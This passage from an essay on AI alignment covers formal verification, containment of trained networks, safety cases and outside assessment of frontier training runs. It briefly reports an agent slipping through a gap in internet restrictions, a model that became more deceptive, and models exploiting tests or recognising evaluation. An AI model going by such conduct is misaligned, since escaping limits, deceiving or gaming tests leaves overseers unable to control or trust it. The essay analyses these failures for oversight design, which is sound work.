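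Rice's theorem also concerns the function a program computes, not the steps it takes to compute it. It doesn't rule out finding a feature, such as the toxic persona in GPT-4o, or decoding an algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues did with their addition network. Most of a large model is still unexplained, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will stay that way.

### Irreducibility and oversight

Wolfram objects more broadly that no list of constraints on AI would ever be enough, because computational irreducibility always produces consequences that nobody expected. He said this in a conversation with the podcaster Joe Walker, which a LessWrong user excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*. A smarter overseer would not solve this problem. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that AI systems can't systematically jump ahead of an irreducible process any more than people can.

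One commenter on the excerpt replied that engineers and social scientists already work with countless variables and still estimate which option is likely to turn out better. A stronger reply is that people can set limits on a process without predicting it, as Wolfram's favourite program, rule 30, shows. Nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of a distant cell in rule 30. But each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so after *t* steps the pattern started by a single black cell can't have spread more than *t* cells in either direction. The proof takes one line, and the limit holds however irreducible the pattern is.

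It is hard to find limits that are both provable and useful. Wolfram considered letting ChatGPT run code on his own computer. A rule against changing any file would be a clear limit, but it would also prevent much of the work he wanted done. Real barriers can also have gaps. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

Walker asked whether irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram said yes, but his reason was that people disagree about what they want AI to be like. He suggested drawing up a couple of hundred principles from which people could choose. The LessWrong user replied that this covers only half the problem, because somebody must still make the system follow the chosen principles. The argument from program space is about that second half, and would still apply if everyone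 agreed on the principles.

### Designing instead of searching

Engineers who design a machine can explain why each part is there, and a reviewer can check that explanation one part at a time. Training produces parts that were kept because they improved a score, and it doesn't provide an explanation for a reviewer to check.

Designed software can sometimes meet an even higher standard. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code. It assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly, but it covered every possible input, which no number of tests could do.

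This approach can't simply replace machine learning, which engineers use where they can't write down the rules. Nor does anyone have a specification of good aims that a system could be proved to meet. A more realistic plan is to surround a trained network with designed parts. For example, a verified operating system could limit which files an agent can open, and a small program could block any payment above a set amount. One commenter on the Wolfram excerpt recommended object-capability security, in which a program can act only on things it has specific permission to use. Proofs about such parts can be valid even if the network's aims are bad, but they protect only against the kinds of harm someone thought to specify.

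Search can also produce things that people can check completely. If an AI system writes a program together with a formal proof that the program meets its specification, a simple proof checker can verify the result, regardless of how the system found the program or what goals the system has. The share of wrong candidates that pass falls from the 1% in the testing arithmetic to practically zero. Selecting programs with such a test is therefore harmless, but only with respect to the property in the specification.

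Chen and colleagues took a small step in this direction. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it couldn't revise after seeing the result. A monitor compared the paper with the code. This gives people an explanation of how the agent trained the network, but not of what the network learned.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any leading developer continues a large reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls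 that an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Several of OpenAI's guidelines address the problems described above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to remove faulty tasks from their training data, penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them. It also wants developers to hide a model's reasoning from automated graders, let models from the training run attack the systems that contain them, store records where no agent can alter them, and have monitors that pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply once people are using a model.

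Mowshowitz thinks following all of this would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that relying on a list of risks leaves out the ones nobody lists. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. That is a sensible addition, because we can learn as much about a model's aims from an attempt as from a success.

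In November OpenAI added outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers' safeguards. Examining that claim addresses what training selects for more directly than any behavioural test does, and Apollo will have access to training data and to versions of models saved during training. Another firm, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

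### Whether ordinary training is enough

Optimists can point out that ordinary training already goes a long way toward producing good behaviour. Pretraining on human text gives a model some grasp of what people value, and further training on a few thousand examples can bring an unfinished model close to the released one on a broad audit. The automated researchers' gains also carried over to tests those researchers had never seen. If good behaviour occupied only a tiny, isolated region of parameter space, low-effort methods like these should not work nearly so well.

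Pessimists have good evidence too. GPT-6.1 Astra became more deceptive than its predecessor even though its developer was testing for deception. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which may have caused GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of pushing ahead. They also warn that some failures have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

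For failures that someone can measure, the optimists currently have the better case. It is less clear whether reducing those failures also reduces the ones that nobody measures. It should if post-training selects a whole character, as the persona selection model suggests, because an assistant that becomes more honest in ten kinds of situation would probably be more honest in an eleventh. Emergent misalignment shows that bad behaviour can spread in this way. But Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can make another worse, so good behaviour may not spread as readily. Training a model to avoid nine of their ten failures and measuring the tenth would be an inexpensive test, at least for models that don't behave well just to pass it.
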